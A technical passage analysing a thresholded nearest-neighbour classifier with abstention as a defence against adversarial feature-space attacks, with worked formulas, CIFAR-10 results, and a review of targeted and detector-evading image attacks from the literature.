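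The density assumption fails if a network scales all its feature vectors to length 1, because the vectors then lie on the surface of a sphere and no finite κ exists. It also fails for data on a flat ten-dimensional sheet in a 512-dimensional space, although such data are especially favorable for keeping abstention low. The forecaster can still work in both cases, because it requires only that the nearest-neighbor distances be spread out, and they usually are. The theorems as stated do not cover these cases, but the guarantee from validation data does.

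### Two segments in a plane

An example in which both rates have explicit formulas shows how the best threshold depends on the data. Class A is spread evenly over a segment of length D, and class B over another segment of length D on the same line, with a gap of r between them. Each class has m training points, the feature space is a plane, and the adversary moves in one random direction. Outlier removal is off. (These data, too, have no density in the plane.)

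A natural input in the middle of a segment has training points on both sides, so the rule abstains if all m points of its class miss an interval of length 2τ. Near an end, part of that interval lies outside the segment, and abstention is more likely. Averaging over the segment gives, for τ ≤ D/2,

D_nat(τ) = [ 2 · (1 − τ/D)^(m+1) + (m − 1) · (1 − 2τ/D)^(m+1) ] / (m + 1).

The adversary only needs to consider the nearest point of the other class, because any direction that comes within τ of a farther point also comes within τ of the nearest one. If the nearest point is at distance r + s, the adversary succeeds with probability (1/π) · arcsin(τ/(r + s)), which is roughly τ/(πr) when r is much larger than D.

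This formula covers only movement along a ray. The random-subspace adversary with n3 = 1 can move along the whole line, which doubles the probability. The table gives the loss for both the ray and the line, with D = 1, r = 10, m = 50 and c = 0.1.

| Threshold τ | Natural abstention rate | Robust error (ray) | Loss (ray) | Loss (full line) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.02 | 13.4% | 0.06% | 1.40% | 1.46% |
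| 0.051 | 0.67% | 0.15% | 0.221% | 0.376% |
| 0.058 | 0.36% | 0.18% | 0.212% | 0.388% |
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 0.30% | 0.305% | 0.608% |
| 0.5 | almost 0% | 1.51% | 1.51% | 3.03% |

For a ray, the loss is lowest near τ = 0.058. For a full line, the minimum is lower, at about τ = 0.051, because the robust error contributes more to the loss. In both cases the best threshold is less than one hundredth of the gap between the classes. A defender who set τ to 0.5, safely below the gap, would have about seven times the minimum loss for a ray and gain almost nothing in coverage. Setting τ slightly too high increases the loss much less than setting it too low. For a ray, the loss is less than 1.5 times its minimum at τ = 0.1, but more than six times its minimum at τ = 0.02.

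The best threshold is of order (D/m) · log(πcrm/D) when r is much larger than D and m is not too small (Theorem 20). More training data lowers it, because the rule can cover the segment with smaller intervals. In the ray version, doubling m to 100 reduces the best τ to about 0.033. A wider gap raises it only slowly, to about 0.085 at r = 100. A formula based on r alone, such as half the separation, would not give these values.

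If abstention is cheap enough, the best rule abstains on everything. For a ray, the slope of the loss at τ = 0 is

l′(0) = 1/(πr) − 2cm/D.

The loss is convex, so τ* = 0 exactly when this slope is not negative, which means 2πcr/D ≤ 1/m. Theorem 20 gives the condition as πcr/D ≤ 1/m, which appears to be missing a factor of two. For example, with D = 1, r = 10, m = 50 and c = 0.0005, the slope is about −0.018, so a small positive threshold gives a lower loss than τ = 0 even though the theorem's condition holds.

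Oddly, the stated condition is correct for the adversary that the rest of the paper uses. For a full line, the first term of the slope becomes 2/(πr), and the condition for τ* = 0 becomes πcr/D ≤ 1/m. The main text of the 2020 preprint gives the correct condition for a ray. The discrepancy doesn't change the order of magnitude in the theorem, but anyone using the condition to decide whether to answer at all should first establish which adversary they are assuming.

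### A separate threshold for each training point

A single threshold for the whole feature space is a compromise when some classes are close together and others are far apart. The 2020 preprint describes an alternative, which the journal version keeps in an appendix. The defender splits the training data into two sets, A and B. Each point a in A gets its own threshold τ_a, the distance from a to the nearest point in B with a different label. For a test point, the rule finds the nearest point a in A and returns its label if the distance between the two points is less than τ_a. Otherwise it abstains.

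This removes the need to choose τ and also limits errors on natural inputs. A natural input can get a wrong answer only if its label differs from that of some point a in A and it lies closer to a than every point of B whose label differs from a's. If B contains m_A/(εδ) points, where m_A is the size of A, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of A, a new natural input meets this condition with probability at most ε.

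For any point a in A, the new input is as likely as each point of B to be the closest one to a with a different label. The chance of this is therefore at most 1/(m_B + 1), where m_B is the size of B. Summing over A, the chance that this happens for at least one point is at most m_A/(m_B + 1), which is less than εδ. This is an average over possible draws of the data. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can greatly exceed its average, then implies that the chance for the data actually drawn is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

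With ε = δ = 0.05, the guarantee requires 400 points in B for every point in A, so a training set of 50,000 leaves only about 124 points near which the rule can answer.

It also doesn't cover attacks. Each τ_a is almost the distance from a to the nearest known point of another class, and in high dimensions many other points of that class are often not much farther away. Suppose a test point is at distance D from a, τ_a is 0.9 D, and there are 512 features. An adversary who can move the point only along a single random line almost never reaches the ball around a, but one who can move it within a random subspace of dimension n3 = 200 almost always does.

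A natural repair is to shrink all the thresholds by a common factor α and answer only if the distance is less than α · τ_a. The nearest point in A does not depend on α, so both rates are monotone in α for the same reason as before. The defender can tune α on a third, independent set of inputs, with the same Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz guarantee. This keeps the advantage of larger balls where the classes are far apart, while the attack still limits their size.

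### Tuning several parameters at once

Recent work on provable tuning mostly measures the difficulty of a problem by its pseudo-dimension. Take N problem instances and a cutoff for the loss on each. If different parameter settings can produce all 2^N patterns of losses above and below the cutoffs, the settings shatter the instances. The pseudo-dimension is the largest N for which this is possible. A classical theorem of Pollard, which Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function*, take as their starting point, shows that a sample of order

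(H²/ε²) · ( pseudo-dimension + log(1/δ) )

is enough to find parameters within ε of the best, for losses between −H and H.

The pseudo-dimension for the threshold τ alone is at most 2. As τ varies, the loss on each validation input jumps at most twice, once at d_i and once at t_i. N inputs therefore divide the possible thresholds into at most 2N + 1 intervals, and the losses are constant within each interval. Shattering three inputs would require eight patterns of losses, but three inputs give at most seven intervals and so at most seven patterns. Pollard's theorem therefore implies that the required sample size does not grow with n2.

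Counting pieces also works for whole tasks. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) uses a guarantee for transferring one parameter between tasks when the loss is piecewise constant. Complexity in this guarantee is the expected number of pieces. With one sampled subspace per input, the abstaining rule's loss on a batch of b inputs has at most 2b + 1 pieces.

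The newer results matter when the defender also tunes how the network is trained. Each setting then produces a different feature map and affects the final loss indirectly, because training finds the weights by minimizing a different objective. *Sample complexity of data-driven tuning of model hyperparameters in neural networks* (2025) handles one such parameter and covers piecewise constant losses, such as the number of classification errors. *Provably Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function* (2026) extends the theory to several parameters and to separate training and validation losses, but Nguyen and Nguyen show that its bounds are looser than necessary.

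Nguyen and Nguyen assume that the training objective is piecewise polynomial in the weights and the tuned parameters. They divide the parameter space into connected regions within which the relevant polynomial conditions stay the same, then bound the pseudo-dimension by counting these regions. For tuning on the training loss itself, they construct hard examples showing that their bounds are tight in some of the quantities that describe the objective and nearly tight in another. For the weighted group lasso, a regression method with a separate penalty for each group of variables, their approach reduces the required sample size by a factor equal to the number of tuned parameters.

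None of this work includes an adversary. Applying it to training parameters and τ together would require showing that the robust error also has the required piecewise structure. It does for a fixed network and a sampled subspace, because the adversary's success depends on comparisons of squared distances, which are polynomials in the feature vectors. If the network must be retrained at each setting, the number of pieces could be enormous, which would require a correspondingly large sample. A defender with a handful of candidate networks can more easily tune τ separately for each one on the same validation set and compare the results. With ten networks and one σ each, Δ rises from 1.48 to 1.83 percentage points at N = 10,000.

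## Testing the rule on trained image representations

Even the best threshold works well only if the feature map keeps the classes apart, and none of the theorems establishes whether a trained network does this. Balcan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes such as cats, trucks and airplanes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They used ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network whose last hidden layer gives n2 = 512 features.

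The experiments compared two final stages, the thresholded nearest-neighbor rule and a linear classifier, on features trained with labels and on features trained without them. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Against an adversary that could move features along one random line, the linear classifier's robust error was 100%. The rule's robust error ranged from 60.5% at a poor setting to 4.8% at a good one, where it abstained on 3.3% of natural inputs.

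### Training features by comparing distances

Ordinary classifier training only has to put each feature vector on the correct side of flat boundaries. The abstaining rule also needs the feature vectors within each class to be close together and the classes to be far apart. Contrastive learning aims for such features by training a network directly on the distances between examples.

For each example i, let R_i be the sum of

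e^(−‖F(x_i) − F(x_j)‖² / T)

over all other examples j with the same label, and let W_i be the same sum over the examples with different labels. The number T > 0, called the temperature, sets how quickly the influence of distant examples fades. The loss in *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* is the average over i of

−log( R_i / (R_i + W_i) ) = log( 1 + W_i / R_i ).

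The fraction on the left is the probability that a randomly picked neighbor has the right label, when closer neighbors are much more likely to be picked. So the loss is a smooth version of the nearest-neighbor rule's error, and training can reduce it in small steps.

Suppose an example has one neighbor with the same label at distance 1, one with a different label at distance 2, and T = 1. Then W_i / R_i is e^(−3), and the loss is 0.049. If the first neighbor moves to distance 2, the loss rises to 0.69. If instead the second neighbor moves to distance 3, the loss falls to 0.0003.

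At a low temperature, the nearest same-class example and the nearest wrong-class example dominate their respective sums. Training then mainly increases the squared distance to the wrong-class example minus the squared distance to the same-class one. This difference also helps determine how far the random-subspace adversary has to move.

In their 2024 slides, Balcan and colleagues describe contrastive training as minimizing the ratio of within-class to between-class distances. This is a fair description of the aim, but the loss also depends on the scale of the distances. Doubling all distances leaves the ratio unchanged but would cut the loss in the example from 0.049 to 0.000006. Doubling all distances and quadrupling T leaves the loss unchanged, so the unit of distance in a feature space is arbitrary. A threshold of τ = 3 may therefore be strict for one trained network and lax for another.

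The self-supervised version uses no labels. It makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping it and shifting its colors, and treats only these copies as belonging together. The loss therefore pushes apart the vectors of photographs of different cats. These vectors still tend to end up near each other, because the network has to map differently cropped and colored pictures to similar vectors, but the loss does not reward this. The supervised version treats all photographs of cats as belonging together.

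Both methods usually compute the loss on the output of a small extra network, the projection head, and discard it after training. The 512 features come from the layer before the projection head, so the loss affects distances between them only indirectly, and the separation has to be measured.

### Computing the attack exactly

Once someone has drawn a random line, geometry alone decides whether the adversary can win on it. Let v be the line's direction, t the distance moved along it, and D_p the distance from the unattacked test point to a training point p. Let s_p be the component of F(p) − F(x) along v. After the move, the squared distance to p is

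D_p² − 2·t·s_p + t².

The term t² is the same for every training point, so the nearest one is the one with the smallest D_p² − 2·t·s_p. The adversary can get the label of a wrong-class training point a exactly when some t, positive or negative, satisfies two conditions:

- D_a² − 2·t·s_a ≤ D_p² − 2·t·s_p for every other surviving training point p, so that a is nearest;
- D_a² − 2·t·s_a + t² ≤ τ², so that the rule answers.

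Each inequality holds on an interval of values of t, possibly an infinite or empty one. The attack succeeds if all the intervals for some wrong-class point a have a value in common. (Exact ties have probability zero.)

In a subspace of dimension n3, the first condition gives a flat boundary for each of the other training points, and the second gives a ball. Looking for a point that satisfies all these conditions is the same kind of convex problem as in tuning τ, with about m constraints, so a solver won't get stuck in a poor local solution.

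The 2020 preprint calls the resulting robustness certified because if the search finds no attack in a subspace, none exists there. A failed attack on pixels doesn't show this, since the attacker may just have searched badly. But the certificate covers only one feature vector and one randomly drawn subspace, and an attack along a different line through the same vector might succeed. The reported robust error is an average over random draws.

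The experiment adds vectors directly to the features instead of changing pixels, whether or not any small change to the photograph could produce those vectors. The experimenters also draw the lines at random, so the results can't show whether real attacks move features in random directions. The trained network contributes only the positions of its feature vectors.

### The linear classifier

The linear classifier's robust error is 100% because the earlier argument about flat boundaries extends to ten classes. Far enough along v, the classifier predicts the class whose score grows fastest in that direction. Far enough along −v, it predicts a different class, so at least one of the two predictions is wrong.

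Letting the classifier abstain near its decision boundaries would not stop this attack. The winning class's lead grows as the adversary moves farther, so the classifier becomes more confident in its wrong answer. To stop the attack, an abstention rule has to use the distance to the training data.

### Error and abstention together

With τ = 3 and no outlier removal (σ = 0), *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* reports a robust error of 40.7% for self-supervised features and 60.5% for supervised ones. Both are below 100% but too high for a usable defense. Under the robust Chow objective, which adds a penalty of c for each natural abstention, abstaining on every input is better unless c is above 0.41 for the self-supervised features and 0.61 for the supervised ones.

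With σ = τ = 2 and supervised features, the robust error is 4.8% and the natural abstention rate is 3.3%. Robust error is never smaller than natural error, so the rule mislabels at most 4.8% of unattacked photographs and labels at least 91.9% of them correctly. At this setting, it does better than abstaining on every input when c exceeds about 0.05.

In their journal abstract, Balcan and colleagues report high robust accuracy with low abstention rates, which is true of this setting but not of τ = 3 with σ = 0. Robust accuracy does not count forced abstentions as errors, so a robust error of 4.8% does not mean that the rule correctly labels 95.2% of attacked photographs.

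### Why the error is so high at τ = 3

By the exact formula, an adversary with one random line almost never succeeds against a test point whose r is more than slightly above τ. When τ = 3, test points with r above 3.08 can therefore contribute very little to the measured error. So about 40% of test inputs with self-supervised features, and about 60% with supervised features, must have a wrong-class training point within 3.08.

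This means τ = 3 is larger than r for many inputs, so the small probabilities in the theory do not apply to them. The supervised features may have done worse here, although they were trained to separate the labels, because more of their inputs have a wrong-class point within 3 units. That could simply be because their whole feature space is on a smaller scale.

A wrong-class training point within τ does not guarantee that the adversary wins, since he also has to make it the nearest one. Let a be a wrong-class training point at distance D_a from the test point, and b a training point of the right class at distance D_b. The places equally far from a and b form a flat border, and its distance from the test point is

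(D_a² − D_b²) / (2‖a − b‖).

The numerator is a difference between squared distances, which contrastive training is designed to increase. Fawzi and colleagues' result on flat boundaries implies that a random line in 512 dimensions typically reaches the border only after about 23 times the shortest distance to it. But the adversary must reach the border while still within τ of a, because beyond that the rule no longer answers with a's label. A larger τ therefore lets the adversary move farther from a.

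The table shows how much this matters with only two training points, a wrong-class point 2 units from the test point and a right-class point in a perpendicular direction. Each entry is the approximate chance that a random line lets the adversary get the wrong label.

| Threshold τ | Right-class point at distance 1.9 | Right-class point at distance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 12% | almost 0% |
| 3 | 48% | almost 0% |
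| 10 | 87% | 13% |
| none | 100% | 100% |

How far the threshold τ can exceed r before an input is at risk depends on how much closer the input is to its own class than to the other. If the two distances are almost equal, the input is at risk unless τ is barely larger than r or below it. With thousands of training points the details are more complicated, because the adversary can use any wrong-class point but has to bring the input closer to it than to every right-class point. The high error at τ = 3 shows that for many inputs the two distances differ too little for a threshold that large.

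### How many points lie closer to their own class

Balcan and colleagues also measured the separation more directly. With self-supervised features, 84.5% of points lie closer to their own class than to any other, and with supervised features, 94.3% do. These shares are high, but a point counts even if its own class is only slightly closer, which the adversary can easily exploit.

The shares limit how well the rule can perform without outlier removal. When an input's nearest training point has the wrong label, the rule gives that wrong label even without an attack if the point is within τ, and abstains otherwise. Every such input therefore adds to the robust error or to the natural abstention rate, whatever the threshold. If the measured shares hold for the test photographs, the two rates must add up to at least 15.5% with self-supervised features and 5.7% with supervised ones.

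The abstaining rule faces an adversary who may move the features any distance along a line. At σ = τ = 2, its error and abstention rates for supervised features add up to 8.1%, only 2.4 percentage points more than the error rate of a plain nearest-neighbor classifier on unattacked photographs, which is about 5.7%. That 5.7% is not a strict minimum for the total, because outlier removal can change which training point is nearest.

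Most of the remaining error therefore comes from the features. To do much better at this setting, a defender would have to train a network that places fewer photographs among those of another class.

### What a larger σ does

Raising σ deletes the training points in the regions where two classes meet. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a plot of 2,000 two-dimensional training points, which form two interlocking half-moons with a noisy zone between them. Their pruning method removes the points in this zone, leaving a gap that widens as the defender prepares for larger attacks.

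In the CIFAR-10 features, a test photograph of a cat in such a zone no longer has a training dog close by. If a training cat remains within τ, the rule labels the photograph correctly, and the photograph is harder to attack. If no training point remains within τ, the rule abstains. A larger σ therefore leads the rule to abstain on unusual photographs, such as those that resemble another class.

The theoretical bound for outlier removal guarantees no protection when σ = τ, so it cannot explain an error as low as 4.8%. The proof counts an attack as successful once it gets within τ of a wrong-class point, even if a right-class point is nearer. An actual attack must also end up nearer to a wrong-class point than to any right-class point, and on real features this requirement provides much of the protection against attacks along a single line.

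Suppose that σ = τ = 2 and a test photograph of a cat lies 0.5 from a surviving cat. Surviving points of different classes are at least 2 apart, so every surviving dog is at least 1.5 from the test point. In the worst case, a dog lies exactly 1.5 away, which is within τ, on the opposite side from the cat. The border between the two is then 0.5 from the test point, but a random line typically reaches it only after about 11 units. The adversary can move only about 1.3 units before leaving the ball of radius τ around the dog, so the attack almost never succeeds.

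The same calculation shows that a test photograph remains exposed if it is about equally far from a cat and a dog left in the training set. It is close to the border, and a short move may be enough to cross it. Outlier removal cannot prevent this because it deletes training points and does not affect where test inputs fall.

### More than one direction

Finding exact attacks is slow when n3, the dimension of the adversary's subspace, is large. With σ = 0, each test photograph has 45,000 wrong-class training points, so a full search over 10,000 test photographs involves 450 million convex problems, each with nearly 50,000 constraints. A distance check immediately eliminates many of these problems, but the rest can still take a long time to solve.

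The 2020 preprint therefore uses an approximate attack for subspaces of up to 200 dimensions. Such a search can save time by trying only a few promising places in the subspace, such as the place closest to each wrong-class training point. If the rule gives a wrong label at any of them, the attack succeeds. If it doesn't, a better move may still exist, so this kind of attack may understate the robust error but can't overstate it, and its result lacks the certificate that the exact computation provides.

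The results for this attack also include abstention percentages, but these use a different denominator from the 3.3% natural abstention rate in the main experiment. They can't be compared with that rate or meaningfully added to the robust error.

The table uses the geometry to estimate the effect of extra dimensions, assuming 512 features and τ = 2. The second column gives the distance of the farthest wrong-class training point that the adversary can typically bring within τ. The third column gives how far the adversary typically has to move to reach a flat border, as a multiple of the shortest distance to it.

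| Adversary's dimensions n3 | Typical reach | Distance to a border |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 22.6 times the shortest |
| 50 | 2.11 | 3.2 times |
| 100 | 2.23 | 2.3 times |
| 200 | 2.56 | 1.6 times |

As the adversary gets more dimensions, his reach grows slowly, but the detour to the border shrinks fast. In the example with the surviving cat at 0.5 and the dog at 1.5, an adversary with 200 dimensions typically reaches the border after about 0.8 units, well within the dog's ball. He almost always gets the label "dog", whereas an adversary restricted to one line almost never does.

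An error of 4.8% against random lines is therefore a poor guide to the error of the same setting against a 200-dimensional subspace. To resist the subspace attack, the rule needs every surviving wrong-class point to be more than about 2.6 units from the test point, and somewhat farther when there are many such points. A defender who expects attacks in many dimensions should lower τ, raise σ relative to τ, or both, and accept more abstentions.

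### How the settings were chosen

The 2020 preprint highlights settings of τ and σ from the same grid of results that it reports, so luck may make the highlighted results look slightly better than they are. The effect should be small. With 10,000 test photographs and one line for each, an error of 4.8% has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. Even picking the luckiest of 20 equally good settings would lower the reported error by only about 0.4 points on average, far less than the drop from 60.5% to 4.8%.

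The standard error doesn't cover differences between training runs. Retraining the network from another random start would produce a different feature space, possibly with a different scale, so τ = 2 might no longer be a good choice. A defender should therefore choose τ and σ anew for each trained network, using one set of held-out photographs, and measure the two rates on another set.

### Measuring separation in another network

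Balcan and colleagues published their code alongside the journal version, so others can rerun the experiment. For a different network or dataset, a defender can get most of the same information from distances alone, without simulating an attack:

1. Compute the feature vectors of the training set, and delete training points closer than σ to another class.
2. For each held-out input, record the distance d to the nearest surviving training point of its own class and the distance r to the nearest one of any other class.
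3. For each candidate τ, count the inputs with d ≤ τ and r > τ/0.97.

With 512 features and 50,000 training points, the rule labels every input in this count correctly when there is no attack, and an adversary with one random line has at most about a 0.6% chance of succeeding on each. For an adversary with 200 dimensions, the second condition becomes r > τ/0.67. The factors for networks with other numbers of features follow from the exact formula.

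The share of inputs outside the count, plus 0.6 percentage points, is an upper limit on the robust error in the held-out sample. This limit is often pessimistic because it counts as errors both the inputs on which the rule abstains and those that have a wrong-class point within τ but a much closer point of their own class. If the limit is acceptable, the defender needs no simulation for the random-subspace model. Otherwise, the exact attack on random lines shows how many of the inputs outside the count the adversary can get misclassified.

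The pairs (d, r) are more useful than a single share like 94.3% because they show how much d and r differ. A dataset with hundreds of similar classes, such as dog breeds, could have far more inputs with d close to r than CIFAR-10, which has ten broad classes. Plotting the pairs for each class also shows which classes a common threshold would work badly for.

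## Checking whether real attacks fit the assumptions

The guarantees for the thresholded nearest-neighbor rule assume that an attacker cannot choose the directions in which he moves a feature vector. The simulated attacks on CIFAR-10 were limited in the same way. Experiments with real changes to images mostly contradict this assumption, because attackers can steer a feature vector toward a target they choose.

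### Directions that are not quite uniform

The adversary's subspace doesn't have to be uniformly random. In Theorem 11, Balcan and colleagues allow any distribution with bounded density. If the density is at most κ times that of the uniform distribution, the robust error is at most of order κ times the uniform-direction bound.

To prove the theorem, consider the set of subspaces that pass within τ of a given wrong-class training point. If a uniform draw lands in this set with probability p, a draw from the other distribution lands in it with probability at most κ·p. Adding up these probabilities over the wrong-class training points gives the theorem.

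This argument needs the set to be measurable, meaning that it has a well-defined probability. Balcan and colleagues rely on the stronger claim that the set is convex (Lemma 22), but this claim is wrong. Their proof mixes two subspaces by adding a multiple of a vector from one to a multiple of a vector from the other. For two different lines through the test point, these mixtures fill a plane instead of forming another line. The theorem still holds because the distance from a training point to a subspace changes continuously as the subspace turns, so the set of subspaces with distance at most τ is closed and therefore measurable.

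The table shows how much concentration the theorem tolerates for an adversary with one line, 512 features, 50,000 training points and τ = r/2.

| Where the adversary's line can point | κ | Bound on robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 1 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹ |
| Within 45° of a fixed axis | 2 × 10⁷⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁷³ |
| Within 30° of a fixed axis | 2 × 10¹⁵⁵ | none |
| Within 6° of a fixed ten-dimensional subspace | about 10⁴⁸⁴ | none |
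| Inside a fixed ten-dimensional subspace | infinite | none |

An attacker who can aim to within 45° of an axis gains almost nothing. In 512 dimensions, nearly all lines within 45° of the axis are close to 45° from it, so they miss a training point on the axis by about 0.7 times the point's distance. Lines within 30° of the axis miss by at most half the distance. If the axis points at a wrong-class training point at distance r, every such line passes within τ of that point, so the attacker can always reach it.

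κ explodes when the directions concentrate in a few dimensions, because it compares the distribution with a uniform draw from all 512. This doesn't always mean danger. If the ten dimensions lead away from the other classes, the adversary never gets near them. But if the wrong-class points lie within those ten dimensions, the relevant number of features is ten. The chance of reaching a single point at distance 2τ then rises from 6 × 10⁻¹⁵⁶ to 0.06%, and with 1,000 such points the union bound is 57%. What matters is whether real attacks move features toward the other classes.

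### Steering features toward a chosen image

The positive results require n3, the dimension of the adversary's subspace, to be well below n2, the number of features. Counting dimensions gives no reason to expect real attacks to meet this requirement. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, from which ResNet-18 computes 512 features. An attacker who can change every pixel may therefore be able to move the features in all 512 dimensions, though probably much farther in some directions than in others.

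Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, tested how closely an attacker can match a chosen feature vector. They took 100 random pairs of photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. In each pair, they altered one photograph to bring its feature vector as close as possible to the other's, changing no pixel value by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The network gave the altered photograph the other one's class in 95% of cases, and never its original class. Other networks gave it the other one's class in 97% to 100% of cases.

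These attacks would also defeat a distance threshold. The altered photograph's features were often much closer to those of the chosen photograph than photographs of the same class usually are to their nearest neighbors. A threshold must be about as large as those usual distances for the rule to answer on ordinary inputs, so the rule would also answer on many of the altered photographs and mislabel them. Depending on the network, 71% to 91% of the altered photographs had exactly the same three nearest neighbors as the chosen one. Sabour and colleagues also found that the altered features did not look like outliers among their new neighbors.

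Attacks can move an image's features toward a target class without explicitly targeting the features. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) compared the features of attacked ImageNet images with those of real images. Many of the attacked images had moved away from their original class, and the great majority had moved closer to the target class. In a random-subspace attack, by contrast, the available directions are unrelated to the target class.

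Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, trained a network to alter any given image so that its features match those of one chosen image. The networks they attacked included some very similar to those Balcan and colleagues used, namely ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the same two kinds of contrastive learning, self-supervised and supervised. On both, 100% of the altered CIFAR-10 test images received the chosen image's class. The result was the same in a retrieval test, which looks up the training images with the nearest features.

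Keeping the network secret would not have helped much. A generator trained against the self-supervised network also worked against the supervised one on 99.8% of images. A generator trained against the supervised network worked against the self-supervised one on 84.8%. Applying the same alteration to every image was far less effective, so the attacker has to compute a separate change for each image.

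Lei and colleagues did not test a distance threshold or give a number for their limit on pixel changes, so it is unclear how many of their altered images would be within τ of a wrong-class training point. But their attack directly minimizes the distance to a chosen feature vector, and an attacker who knows the training set can choose a training image as the target.

### Detectors and attackers who know about them

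Attacked inputs often differ measurably from natural ones if the attacker doesn't know about the detector. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reports that a detector based on distances in feature space flagged 98% of standard attacks on a CIFAR-10 network, with a false alarm rate of 5%. Attacks that aim only to cross a decision boundary tend to land in unusual parts of feature space, where abstention works well.

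Detectors usually fail once the attacker takes them into account. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated all ten detectors they examined. Against attackers who knew how the detectors worked, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One detector caught 98.5% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of it, but an attack designed to evade it succeeded every time, with changes to the image only about 10% larger.

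Carlini and Wagner also found that the most obvious way to attack a detector often makes it look much stronger than it is. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) found the same problem with a defense proposed by Papernot and McDaniel. Deep k-nearest neighbors looks up the 75 nearest training examples at several layers of a network and computes a credibility score from how well their labels agree. Its accuracy on handwritten digits was 98.8% without an attack and 88.9% under the attack its designers had used to test it. Sitawarin and Wagner reduced this to 17.4% with changes of at most 0.2 per pixel on a scale of 0 to 1.

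The set of training points that count as neighbors changes abruptly as the input changes. Sitawarin and Wagner's attack replaces this abrupt change with a smooth function, so the attacker can improve the input in small steps. Rejecting inputs with low credibility, which amounts to abstaining, helped only partly. At a cutoff of 0.1, 28% of the successful attacks still passed the credibility check, and accuracy on clean digits fell to 91.2%. With changes of up to 0.3, 43% passed. Sitawarin and Wagner got these results without trying to raise the credibility of their attacked images.

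The thresholded rule uses distance instead of agreement among neighbors, so these numbers don't directly apply to it. But its threshold makes the attacker's goal simpler, since he only has to get within τ of one wrong-class training point and make that point the nearest.

The main attack that Borji studied shows how easily an attacker can meet a requirement on feature distance. It changes an image until people no longer recognize it, while the network still gives it the original label. This is the reverse of an ordinary attack, but it raises the same problem for a detector. The feature-distance detector at first flagged all of these images, but it flagged none once the attacker also minimized the feature distance. Even then, the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. The attacker didn't need the detector's exact parameters, because the same images also evaded a detector fitted to different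 data. A nearest-neighbor detector that compared only the directions of feature vectors flagged none of the images even before the attacker minimized the distance.

A defender can make attacks harder to aim by keeping part of the defense secret. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a detector that uses a secret string of bits to compute extra features, then checks whether they are consistent with the network's own features. It caught 97% to 98% of ordinary attacks, but only 84% to 90% of attacks by someone who knew the whole design except the secret bits. The defender adds this randomness, whereas the random-subspace model assumes that the network already provides it. The protection therefore depends on keeping the bits secret.

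### Neural collapse

The other main assumption, that the classes are well separated in feature space, has better evidence. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) found that when training continues long enough, the feature vectors of each class gather around the class mean. They called this neural collapse. Balcan and colleagues cite it as a reason to expect that test points are usually far from training points of other classes.

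Fully collapsed features would be close to ideal for the thresholded rule. Each class would fit into one tiny ball, so a small τ would be enough and a few dozen training points could cover ten classes, as in the earlier example with ten classes on ten axes. Test images don't collapse as completely as training images, which is why the features of some CIFAR-10 test photographs land among those of the wrong class.

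This collapse also weakens the case for assuming that attacks move features in random directions. The ten class means span at most nine dimensions, so nearly all the variation in a collapsed ten-class feature space lies in nine of its 512 dimensions. A linear classifier trained on such features responds almost only to movement in those nine, so an attacker who wants to change its prediction will push the features along them. The network has also learned to respond to its input mainly in these dimensions, so small input changes may well have their largest effect there.

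The table compares a random subspace drawn from all 512 dimensions with one drawn from the nine-dimensional space that the class means span. The test point is at its own class mean, and τ is 0.3 times the distance to another class mean. Each entry is the chance that the attack gets within τ of that other mean.

| Adversary's dimensions n3 | Drawn from all 512 dimensions | Drawn from the nine dimensions |
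|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 10⁻²⁵⁰ | 0.002% |
| 4 | below 10⁻²⁵⁰ | 0.8% |
| 8 | below 10⁻²⁵⁰ | 60% |
| 9 | below 10⁻²⁵⁰ | 100% |

An attacker who can move the feature vector only along a single random line remains nearly harmless even in nine dimensions, partly because collapse leaves only nine targets instead of tens of thousands. But an attacker who controls all nine dimensions can put the vector exactly on the mean of any class, as Lei and colleagues nearly did. With only two classes, the means span a single line, and an attacker who can move along it always succeeds.

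Evidence of neural collapse supports the assumption about separation, but it also makes the dimension count of 512 misleading. A defender with collapsed features should also calculate the bounds with nine dimensions, to see how much the bounds depend on the attack ignoring the class means.

### The model as an abstraction

Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that their model is an abstraction. In a real network, the features could move only a limited distance, and the available directions would not form an exact subspace. They consider the model worth studying for the insight it gives into networks where a small change to the input can move the features a long way.

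They also don't suggest designing new networks to resist this adversary. They have in mind someone who has already trained a network, perhaps with adversarial training, and finds that attackers can still move many inputs across its decision boundaries.

This is a reasonable defense of the model, but it doesn't justify applying the model's numbers to real attacks. The model isolates one benefit of abstention, which is that an attacker who can push the features far but can't aim them will usually end up far from all training data. The feature-distance detector that caught 98% of standard attacks probably benefited from this. But the experiments with targeted attacks show that a capable attacker can aim the features, and the bounds don't cover that case. A robust error of 10⁻¹⁵⁰ therefore applies only to random directions and is no reason for confidence against attackers who know the network.

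### When features can move only a limited distance

A defender who can limit how far an attack moves the features doesn't need any assumption about directions. Suppose the attacker can change the input by at most ε, and the feature map is L-Lipschitz. The features then move by at most Lε. Every wrong-class training point is at least r away from the original feature vector, so it is at least r − Lε away from the attacked one. The rule therefore never gives a wrong label if

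r ≥ τ + Lε.

(If the two sides are exactly equal, this requires the version of the rule that answers only at distances strictly below τ.)

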